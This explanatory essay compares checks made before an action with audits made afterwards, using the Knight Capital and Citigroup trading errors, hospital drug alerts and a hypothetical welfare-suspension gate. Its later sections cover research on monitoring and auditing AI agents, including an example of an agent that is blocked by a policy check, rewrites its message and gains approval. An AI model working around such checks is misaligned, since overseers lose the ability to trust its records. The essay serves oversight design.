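The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to stop certain orders before they reach the market. These include orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They also include orders that exceed limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker must keep a written description of its controls and review their effectiveness at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

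A program can decide most of these questions from the order, the firm's recent trading and a limit that someone has set. But the legal duty applies to the broker's system of controls rather than to each order, so a broker can comply and still send a mistaken order, or break the rule before any order goes wrong. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement with a large broker, dates the violation from July 2011, more than a year before the accident that exposed it.

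### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. It used a program called SMARS to split each customer's order (the parent order) into smaller child orders and send them to the market. SMARS still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

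In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation. When the market opened on 1 August, that server ran Power Peg for 212 small customer orders and kept sending child orders because it no longer counted completed trades. In about 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares. It lost more than $460 million.

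Knight had several checks and monitoring tools, as well as an early sign of trouble.

| Check or signal | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks for mistaken orders in earlier systems | They came before SMARS, where the fault arose |
| A limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, as these were |
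| A $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades collected | No program used the limit to stop orders |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It showed trades only after they had happened, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits |
| 97 emails before the market opened, with the error "Power Peg disabled" | Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them |

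The first of the five conditions for a valid approval failed here because the orders that reached the market were not the ones the earlier systems had checked. Limiting the size of each child order would have helped little, since the average trade was only about 100 shares. The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have shown that the router was still trading for customers whose orders were complete.

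A limit on Knight's total positions would also have worked if it could have stopped orders. After 45 minutes Knight had unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning, which is an average of $2.5 million a second. At that pace, a $200 million limit would have stopped trading in under a minute and a half.

Knight's staff tried to repair the system while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

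Knight had reviewed its controls before the market access rule took effect. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC held that this did not certify that the controls themselves complied. Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

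### Citigroup, May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion. The Financial Conduct Authority traced what happened to the order and, alongside the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined the firm.

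| Stage | Value |
|---|---|
| Basket the trader intended | $58 million |
| Basket the trader entered | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the next system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after starting to trade | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

The hard blocks stopped 56% of the basket by value. They cancelled any order for a single stock that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares, which removed 58 of the 349 orders. The other 291 orders averaged about $670 million each, while the orders in the intended basket would have averaged about $166,000. Three days after the accident, the firm cut the $2 billion limit to $250 million.

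Citigroup's New York desk had a hard block on baskets worth more than $4 billion, but the London desk had none. The same block in London would have cancelled the whole order. It would not have caught every such mistake, since a $3 billion basket would have been about 50 times too large but still below the limit.

London had a soft block for baskets over $100 million. The order triggered it, but a price feed was down, so the warning showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. The same fault had already misled the trader on the order screen. Without a price, the field that normally showed the basket's value showed the quantity multiplied by −1. The result was −58,000,000, which was the figure the trader expected apart from the sign.

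The warning about the basket's total was at the bottom of a list of 711 alerts, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. Of these, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings, and only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings" and clicked the second without reading the whole list. Another window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

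Earlier signs suggested that such clicks had become routine. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader explained that the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits. That August, the firm's internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate. *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design*, a commentary by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the screen may even have trained traders to dismiss warnings.

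The people monitoring trades did not catch the error either. One team received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and did not pass them on. A second team's software filtered out most of the alerts it should have shown, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order. The trader had noticed the mistake while looking at the desk's positions. The firm lost $48 million on the trades and paid fines of about £61.6 million.

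### Testing hospitals with dangerous orders

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the system compares the drug, dose and route with the patient's record, which may include allergies, other medicines, diagnoses, age and laboratory results. The rules usually come from a commercial database, and each hospital decides which to switch on. If a rule matches, the system responds with a soft block, usually a warning, or a hard block.

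The Leapfrog Group, an American patient safety organisation, runs an annual test of these systems. A hospital enters invented patients into its working system, and a clinician then orders drugs for them and records the system's response. Nearly all the dangerous orders come from real cases in which patients were injured or died. The test also includes harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings on them, because a system that warned about everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

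*National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) analysed results from 2,314 hospitals over ten years. The table gives the average share of dangerous orders that produced a warning or a block.

| Type of danger | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 92.9% | 98.4% |
| All simpler checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| All more complex checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |
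| Drug unsuitable for the patient's diagnosis | 20.4% | 33.2% |
| Drug unsuitable for the patient's age | 17.7% (2011) | 33.2% |
| **Overall** | **53.9%** | **65.6%** |

In 2018, hospitals missed about a third of the dangerous orders overall, and two thirds of those that were dangerous because of the patient's diagnosis or age. The trend is hard to interpret because the number of hospitals taking the test rose from 157 to 1,812. Taking the test was also voluntary, so hospitals that did not take it may have had worse systems.

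Rules already existed for most of the missing warnings. Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, ran a Leapfrog test on one commercial database with every warning switched on, and it scored 94%. Hospitals using the same database in 2018 averaged 65.7%, with individual scores from 24.2% to 100%. The database caught every test order for drugs unsuitable for the patient's age, while the hospitals caught 22%.

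Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the database, and the 94% came from a single version of the test. The result also doesn't measure how many unnecessary warnings the full set of rules would produce in a working hospital. Hospitals switch off warnings partly to avoid unnecessary ones, so it would be misleading to treat 94% as a score they could easily reach.

Missing data is another reason. The database has rules about drugs that harm a fetus, but many hospitals struggle to keep an accurate record of which patients are pregnant, and the warning cannot appear if the record is wrong. Even so, local choices seem to matter a great deal. In 2024, scores ranged from 26% to 89% in one group of 16 hospitals that shared the same software. Almost 3,000 hospitals took the test that year, and recent average scores have been about 75%.

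### How often doctors override warnings

A Leapfrog score counts a warning as a success even if a doctor would dismiss it. In normal use, the share of dangerous orders that the system stops also depends on how often people heed correct warnings, so the false negative calculation for soft blocks must include that rate.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, measured what happened to 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged at a Shanghai hospital in 2024. The hospital used three levels of response.

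| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions not issued |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.9% |

The levels covered different problems, so the type of block does not fully explain the differences. The hospital had assigned many doubtful indications, meaning drugs that did not match the recorded diagnosis, to the reminder level, where doctors could ignore them. As a rough guide, if a system flagged 75% of dangerous orders and doctors heeded 54% of the warnings, it would stop only about 41% of the dangerous orders. Doctors may well heed the most serious warnings more often.

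At two other hospitals, doctors overrode more than 90% of the warnings studied. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that doctors at a hospital in Alabama overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy warnings examined from 2023. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of warnings about drug combinations.

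An override can be the right decision. In Alabama, only 9.7% of the warnings were for the exact drug recorded as the patient's allergy, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the prescribed drug before, and in 52% of all cases they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues therefore think the hospital might be able to safely suppress 52% to 70% of the warnings. This assumes that patients tolerated the earlier doses, which the administration records alone do not show.

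That study did not assess whether each override was appropriate. Adrian Wong and colleagues did so in a 2018 study of intensive care, and judged about 82% appropriate. Masud and colleagues also cite research in which inappropriate overrides carried six times the risk of drug harm that appropriate ones did. If both figures applied to one hospital, the 18% of overrides that were inappropriate would account for more than half of the harm from overrides.

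### Evidence that wrong warnings make people ignore right ones

High override rates alone do not prove alert fatigue, the tendency to stop paying attention after too many unhelpful warnings. Doctors who read every warning carefully would still override most of them if most were wrong. A better test is whether doctors' responses change with the facts of the case.

In Alabama, doctors overrode warnings at almost the same rate whether the patient had received the drug before (98.9%) or had no record of receiving it (98.8%). They also overrode 98.5% of warnings about allergies with potentially life-threatening reactions. Doctors there told the researchers informally that they often expected a false alarm and picked a meaningless reason to dismiss the warning.

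*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning about common painkillers that appeared only for patients with particular gene variants. Doctors overrode the warning in 37% of 2,361 cases. They overrode it 60% of the time when the patient had used such a painkiller before, and 4% of the time otherwise. They seem to have read the warning and considered the patient's history, though earlier use may not have been a good reason to dismiss it.

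The two studies involved different drugs and risks, so the number of false alarms may not explain the whole difference. Override rates are not always high, however. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports that, in a sample of 46,212 warnings, doctors in Saudi Arabia overrode only 22% to 29%, depending on the type of visit.

Targeted warnings can also come too late. The review *Evaluating EHR-Integrated Digital Technologies for Medication-Related Outcomes and Health Equity* describes a system that produced warnings for only 0.4% of drug orders. Clinical assessment found 85% of the warnings valid, but 60% came after the patient had received the drug, because the patient's condition had changed. A check at the time of ordering could not have caught those cases.

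### Which checks can be hard blocks

A hard block is practical when almost no legitimate action would trigger it. Numerical limits often meet this condition because the organisation can set them far outside its normal business. At Citigroup, some orders triggered a soft block if they exceeded 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume and a hard block at 95%. A trader may have a good reason to sell a third of a normal day's volume, but will rarely have one to sell nearly all of it.

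The limit can be a restricted set of options instead of a number. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is dangerous if injected into the fluid around the spine. Some hospitals let doctors order it only for injection or infusion into a vein, so the dangerous option does not appear on the screen. This prevents the error without a warning.

Checks on a drug's suitability are harder to enforce with a hard block. A drug that is risky for most 80-year-olds may still be the best choice for one of them, and the reason may not be in a form the software can use, so a block would prevent proper treatment. Hospitals therefore use warnings, but doctors may stop reading them if most are unnecessary. In the welfare example, a hard block would suit the 14-day notice period, but an automatic warning about possible hardship might be routinely dismissed.

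Numerical limits also depend on what the number counts. A number that is plausible in one unit can be wrong in another, as the Citigroup trader's 58 million was. The Shanghai hospital's ordering system had a default dose of 2 for a nasal spray, meaning two sprays in each nostril. The checking software read it as two sprays in total, the correct dose for a child, so it approved children's prescriptions for twice that dose. The software flagged two to four wrong doses of this spray a month before pharmacists corrected the rule in April 2024. In May it flagged 3,022.

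The people a hard block restrains must also be unable to change it. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup traders changed a maximum-size limit in a price-quoting system about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. Thirty-one of those changes raised the limit. The traders did not know they needed approval.

### Systems with no person at the screen

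A fully automated system has nobody to dismiss a soft block, so its designers must decide whether a warning stops the action, refers it to a person or is only logged. If the warning is only logged, the action takes effect as though there had been no check. If the warning stops the action, the soft block becomes a hard one, and the organisation must accept that false positives will stop legitimate actions.

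Referring the action to a person brings back the problem of fatigue. In the earlier example, the welfare gate referred 50 unusual suspensions a day and 48 were lawful, so a caseworker would have good reason to expect the next one to be lawful too. Time pressure can weaken the review further. In Shanghai, pharmacists who were online could review a doctor's reason for keeping a flagged prescription, but the system issued the prescription if they did not respond within 30 seconds. This happened in 295 of 1,384 reviews.

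Software does not tire of warnings as doctors do, so the hospitals' override rates cannot predict how often an AI agent would ignore one. But people still choose the thresholds and decide which checks to run. When markets became more volatile in March 2020, Citigroup raised its threshold for suspending an order from a 5% price movement to 15%, and did not review the change until after the accident two years later. Hospitals similarly switch off rules that produce too many warnings. An automated system can therefore lose its protection because its administrators tire of warnings, even if nobody overrides an individual warning.

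Citigroup had an accident of this kind in May 2021. The business had asked engineers to turn off some checks in its order router because an earlier system already performed them. A software bug also turned off the router's check for duplicate child orders. When a client later sent an order for automatic execution, the router generated about 600 orders a second and more than a million in total. The firm's monitoring staff did not notice because the disabled check sent no alerts. The exchange discovered the problem, and Citigroup's staff stopped the orders by hand.

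The trading accidents suggest that an automated system needs a limit on its total activity, enforced at the last point before its actions take effect. If the welfare system normally suspends 500 payments a day, the agency could have the payment system refuse any suspension after the thousandth until somebody investigates. This would limit the damage from a fault that made every claimant's income appear 100 times too high, but it would not catch a rule that wrongly suspended 20 people a day. Knight and Citigroup could use limits on size and volume to contain their losses, but the welfare agency must also justify each suspension.

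## Audit after the fact compared with checking beforehand

On 20 May the welfare gate had the proposed suspension and the registers as they stood that day. An auditor who opens the file in September may have much more information. By then the mail room may have found an appeal postmarked 17 May, or the landlord may have evicted the claimant. The auditor might also compare several hundred files and find that a dozen suspended claimants live in the flooded district.

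*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues for more attention to this later stage, because some harms from AI systems emerge only in use and even sophisticated advance assessments cannot reliably predict them. The flood order is a small example, since no rule mentioned it but a claimant in the district could complain.

Audits have gaps too. If the claimant gives up without complaining, the file may look the same in September as it did in May. If the tax office has since corrected the April income, the auditor may be unable to tell which figure the gate used. By the time of the audit, the payment has already stopped, so the auditor can only help repair the damage.

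### How much a finished record reveals

*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares what automated methods can detect before, during and after an AI agent's run, using 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs. The table shows the best result in four of its tests, next to the result of a trivial method that flags everything in the first test and guesses in the others.

| When | Task | Best result | Trivial method |
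|---|---|---|---|
| Before a run | Find permissions the agent does not need | F1 of 0.695 | 0.601 |
| During a customer service run | Predict failure from the steps so far | AUC of 0.645 | 0.498 |
| After a customer service run | Detect failure from the complete record | AUC of 0.665 | 0.498 |
| After a failed run | Name the step with the decisive mistake | 45.2% correct | 11.9% |

F1 combines the share of flagged permissions that were unnecessary with the share of unnecessary permissions that the method flagged. AUC is the chance that a method gives a random failed run a higher risk score than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only the two customer service tests use the same runs and measure, so the table can't show whether auditing is easier before a run or after it.

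In the customer service tests, the complete record added little. The methods used only the size and structure of each run, and the researchers withheld the outcome because the methods had to predict it. An auditor who had a customer's complaint would have an easier task. Waiting therefore probably helps more because later facts become available than because the log is longer.

Language models also had difficulty explaining known failures. The best of eleven, GPT-5.5, chose the same decisive step as human reviewers in only 45.2% of 126 failed runs. In a separate test, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45% to 50%. If the welfare agency asked such a model where its system went wrong, the answer would always be plausible but might be right only about half the time.

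Some of the better scores came from quirks in the data. Failed runs on software tasks tended to be shorter, so a method that used only the size of the run reached an AUC of 0.794 a quarter of the way through. But Zhao and colleagues calculated the quarter mark from the run's final length, which a live monitor would not know. In one set of configurations, the necessary permission always came first, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item got a perfect score. An agency that tests its auditors on invented cases should look for similar giveaways.

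### Questions that the record leaves open

An audit can fail even if every suspension is logged. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) allow three verdicts when somebody checks a record against a rule: the action complied, the action broke the rule, or there is too little information in the record to tell. They prove that the third verdict follows whenever the rule depends on information that no relevant entry contains. Logging more suspensions does not help, because the new entries lack the same information.

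Their measure of this problem is the share of rules that a record can settle:

share settled = (rules with a verdict of "complied" or "broken") / (all rules)

The welfare law has five requirements, on income, notice, appeals, hardship and the written decision. Suppose the log contains both income figures, the number of open appeals and the caseworker's finding on hardship, but only the word "pass" for the notice and nothing about the decision letter. An auditor can then determine whether three of the five requirements were met. If the log also included the date of the notice, the auditor could check four, and with the date of the letter, all five.

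The measure covers only rules that a program can check. For hardship, the program checks only that a caseworker recorded a finding. Even at 100%, the measure doesn't show whether the suspension caused undue hardship, and Nian and colleagues list questions of this kind as an unsolved problem.

The definition is also strict, because a record that lacks any field used in a rule cannot settle that rule. Suppose the agency writes all the conditions for a suspension as one rule, and the record shows an open appeal but no notice date. The open appeal made the suspension unlawful whatever the date was, yet the record cannot settle the rule without the date. The agency can avoid this by writing each condition as a separate rule.

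The record must also include the steps that led to an approval. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the last attempt, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. In the welfare agency, the gate might block a suspension because an appeal is open. If an employee then closes the appeal's entry in the register and the system tries again, a record of only the second attempt would look like that of any lawful suspension.

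### What to record for each decision

The following entries would let an auditor test an approval instead of just reading it.

| Entry | What the auditor can test |
|---|---|
| The proposal as the gate received it, and who or what made it | Whether the gate checked the action that took effect, and who started it |
| Every value the gate read, with its source, the period it covers and the time of reading | Whether the data were true and up to date |
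| The version of the rule set and the result of every condition | Whether the gate applied its rules correctly |
| The legal provision and the reason for acting | Whether the letter to the claimant gives the same grounds |
| Each human approval, with the facts it relied on | Whether the approval still applied |
| Earlier blocks, dismissed warnings and failures of the gate | Whether somebody worked around the gate, or it did not run |
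| The time of the action and its number in the payment system | Whether facts could have changed after the check |

Empty fields are ambiguous, since a blank under "dismissed warnings" could mean that there were none or that nobody recorded them. The gate should write "none" when there were none. The auditor also needs records that the gate cannot supply, above all the payment system's own list of suspensions, the complaints and the tribunal decisions.

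An auditor must be able to trust the log as well. Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels. The lowest lets anyone with access change an entry unnoticed. The second prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. The third gives each entry a code that depends on the one before it, so a later change breaks the chain of codes. The highest also signs the entries, so an outsider can verify them without relying on the agency's computers. The protection must be in place from the start. If the agency signs its May log in September, the signature proves only that nobody has changed the log since September.

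Keeping good records need not slow a system down much. The researchers' gate, Aegis, wrote signed and chained records and delayed each action by a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Reconstructing events without records works much less well. In one test, the researchers removed all labels showing which of several agents had written which text. A method that had hidden statistical patterns in the agents' writing still attributed 21% to 24% of the text correctly, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method could not check whether the agents had complied with rules. This evidence comes from tools the researchers built themselves, and they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

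Detailed records also conflict with privacy, because the log would hold the incomes and family circumstances of everyone the system considers. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the tension with data minimisation but don't resolve it.

### Proving which rule the agency applied

An authority can use cryptography to prove some things about a decision while keeping the personal data secret. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) aim for what they call procedural regularity, which means that the authority fixes its rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, and then applies the same rule in every case.

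The main tool is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency computes a short code from its rule set and publishes the code on 1 May, for instance in an official gazette. Nobody can work out the rules from the code, and the agency cannot later produce different rules that match it. If a court orders the agency to disclose the rule set in September, the court can use the code to verify that the rules are the same ones the agency had on 1 May.

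A dishonest agency could publish a code for a meaningless file, or refuse to open the envelope. Kroll and colleagues therefore add zero-knowledge proofs, which convince others that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The agency makes three commitments:

- A, to the rule set
- B, to the claimant's records
- C, to the decision

It then proves that applying A to B gives C. Anyone could check the proofs for a day's 500 suspensions without learning any claimant's income.

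Such a proof would show that the gate evaluated its rules correctly and that the agency did not change them for one person. Kroll and colleagues note that it does not show that the rules are lawful or good policy. Robodebt could have supplied a valid proof for every debt it calculated as planned. The method also does not detect false records, so a proof based on a wrong income figure would still be valid.

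Commitments can also protect the audit. Kroll and colleagues warn that someone making a random choice by computer can repeat it until the result suits them. An agency picking 3,000 suspensions for review could draw several samples and keep the one with the fewest embarrassing cases. To rule this out, it could first commit to the full list of suspensions and then derive the sample from a number it does not control, such as the result of a public lottery draw.

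### How much harm each approach leaves

Suppose the system makes 1,000 forbidden proposals, and each does one unit of harm if it takes effect. The gate with the false-negative rate calculated earlier, m = 16.2%, leaves 162 units. An audit stops nothing, but it finds a share *d* of the unlawful suspensions and undoes a share *r* of the harm in those. The harm that remains is

gate alone: 1,000 × m
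audit alone: 1,000 × (1 − d·r)
both: 1,000 × m × (1 − d·r)

If the audit finds half of the unlawful suspensions and undoes 80% of the harm in them, it leaves 600 units of harm by itself and about 97 when combined with the gate. Even an audit that found every case would leave 200 units, more than the gate does alone. But a gate with the 81% miss rate from the stress test of Claude Code's classifier would leave 810 units, more than either audit.

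The figure of 97 assumes that the audit finds the gate's misses as easily as it finds other unlawful suspensions. If the auditors only rerun the gate's rules on the data in its log, they get the same answers and the harm stays at 162 units. Fifty of the 162 unlawful suspensions had bypassed the gate, and running the rules on the payment system's list instead would flag about 44 of them. Undoing 80% of that harm would leave about 127 units. To find the 95 suspensions that no rule addresses, the auditors have to work from the law and the claimants' circumstances.

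Finding half would also be difficult. A random sample of 3,000 would contain only about five of the 162, so it would help the agency estimate the error rate but correct very few errors. To find 81, the agency would have to examine around half of all suspensions or rely on claimants to complain.

An audit's value depends heavily on how much of the harm it can undo. In the table, the audit always finds half of the harm.

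| Share of harm the audit can undo | Audit alone leaves | Gate and audit leave |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 81 |
| 80% | 600 | 97 |
| 50% | 750 | 122 |
| 20% | 900 | 146 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 162 |

A suspended payment may start near the top of this table and move down. If the agency pays the arrears after a week, it repairs most of the damage, but after three months the claimant may have lost their flat. The delay before a violation becomes detectable, which Nian and colleagues call audit detection latency, therefore matters almost as much as the share of violations found. If an agent emails medical records to a stranger, that violation starts at the bottom of the table.

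Even if an audit can't undo anything, it may still protect the next person. Suppose the flood order caused all 95 suspensions that no rule addressed, and an auditor's discovery leads the programmers to add a rule for it. The next 1,000 forbidden proposals of the same kind would then leave about 69 units instead of 162. Similarly, in Wu's incidents, the new checks mostly guarded against repeats of failures that somebody had already discovered.

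These figures count only forbidden proposals. They leave out the work of reviewing and the delays the gate causes to lawful actions, both of which can make audit the better choice where mistakes are easy to reverse.

### Prior regulation and later liability

Economists have studied a similar choice between regulating a risky activity in advance and making people pay for the harm afterwards. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors that determine which is preferable: who knows more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm can pay for it, whether the victims are likely to sue, and what each method costs to administer.

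In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), the first three become a formula. A party spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability of an accident, *p(x)*. An accident does harm *h*. Society wants the party to choose the *x* that minimises

x + p(x)·h

The party owns assets *y*, and victims sue with probability *q*. Under liability alone, it minimises

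x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

Suppose a start-up has 200,000 euros, its AI system could do a million euros of harm, and the victims sue half the time. The start-up expects an accident to cost it 100,000 euros, a tenth of the harm, so it takes too little care.

Regulation has a different weakness in the model. The regulator does not know how dangerous each party is, so it sets one standard based on the average. That standard is too strict for the safer parties and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Regulation alone is better than liability alone when few victims sue, when the party cannot pay or when all parties pose similar risks. If suits are certain and the party can always pay, liability alone works best. Between these extremes, Shavell favours using both. The prior standard should then usually be lower than under regulation alone, because the threat of liability makes the more dangerous parties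 do more than the minimum.

The welfare gate has more information than the regulator in this model, since it reads each claimant's income and notice date. But it tests for hardship with a fixed savings limit, so like the regulator it applies one standard to everybody. A caseworker or a later tribunal can find out much more about each claimant's hardship.

A government agency can usually pay compensation, but the money comes from public funds rather than from the officials who chose the rules, so the threat of liability may influence them less than the model assumes. Private developers are more likely to be unable to pay. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes this problem for AI legal services, which often come from young companies with little money, and adds that many providers limit their liability in their terms of service.

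People are unlikely to sue when the loss is small or hard to prove, and a claimant without income can rarely afford a lawyer. According to *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, opaque software makes suing even harder, because victims need expertise and costly disclosure to prove what caused the harm and who was at fault. These conditions favour checking the decision before the suspension.

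Administrative costs are less clear. Running a gate costs almost nothing per decision, but writing its rules and reviewing the cases it refers can be expensive. Liability incurs costs only when somebody makes a claim, but each claim may take months.

An audit can strengthen liability by giving claimants the evidence they need. If good records raise the chance of a successful claim for a lost 900 euros from 2% to 10%, the agency's expected payout per unlawful suspension rises from 18 to 90 euros. That is still far below the 900-euro harm, so the agency would also need a check before each suspension.

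### Judging a decision by its outcome

Auditors know how a decision turned out, and this can distort their judgement. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war and estimate how likely each possible ending had been. Those who had been told which ending occurred rated it as more likely than others did, an effect called hindsight bias. A related effect is outcome bias, where people think worse of a decision because it ended badly. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported in 1988 that people rated the same medical decision less favourably if the patient died.

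An auditor who reads about an eviction may therefore conclude that the caseworker should have foreseen it on 15 May. Fear of such judgements could make the agency overcautious, leading it to keep paying people who were no longer entitled to the money or to abandon a useful system.

One proposal for AI risk management borrows the business judgment rule from company law. Under that rule, a court asks whether a manager acted in good faith, in the company's interest and on adequate information, not whether the decision turned out well. A regulator applying this approach to the EU's AI Act would examine what a developer knew about a risk, how it chose its measurements and why it accepted the risk that remained. An unforeseeable accident would not by itself prove that the developer had managed the risk badly.

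The approach suits decisions under uncertainty, such as how much testing a system needs before use. But company law developed it for managers who take risks with their own company, whereas the agency takes risks with other people's income. A court that looks only at the process may also reward extensive documentation. A developer could choose the one fairness measure on which its system does well and document that choice thoroughly. The good-faith test is meant to catch this, provided the developer has to explain why it rejected the other measures.

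For a single suspension, the auditor should separate whether it was lawful from whether anyone was at fault. If an appeal was pending on 20 May, the suspension was unlawful even though nobody had opened the letter, and the agency owes the claimant the money. Blame depends on what the staff knew or could have found out. One letter delayed by a day suggests less fault than a mail room that management knew was three weeks behind. The gate's record helps the auditor judge fault because it preserves the facts the agency had at the time.

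### Reasons written afterwards

An agency under investigation has an incentive to find better reasons than those it acted on. Under *Chenery*, an American court would disregard the later reasons, but it first has to know which ones they are. If the agency recorded and committed to a reason on 20 May, the court can compare it with the letter of 3 June.

An auditor who compares the record with the letter can detect that the reason changed, but not that it was insincere. If a language model wrote "income above limit" for every proposal while a fraud score selected the claimants, the record and the letter would still match. An auditor could test for this by rerunning the system on the same files with the fraud score changed. If the proposals change while the incomes stay the same, the stated reason was incomplete. This test is possible only if the agency has kept the old model and its inputs,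 including those for people the system considered but did not select.
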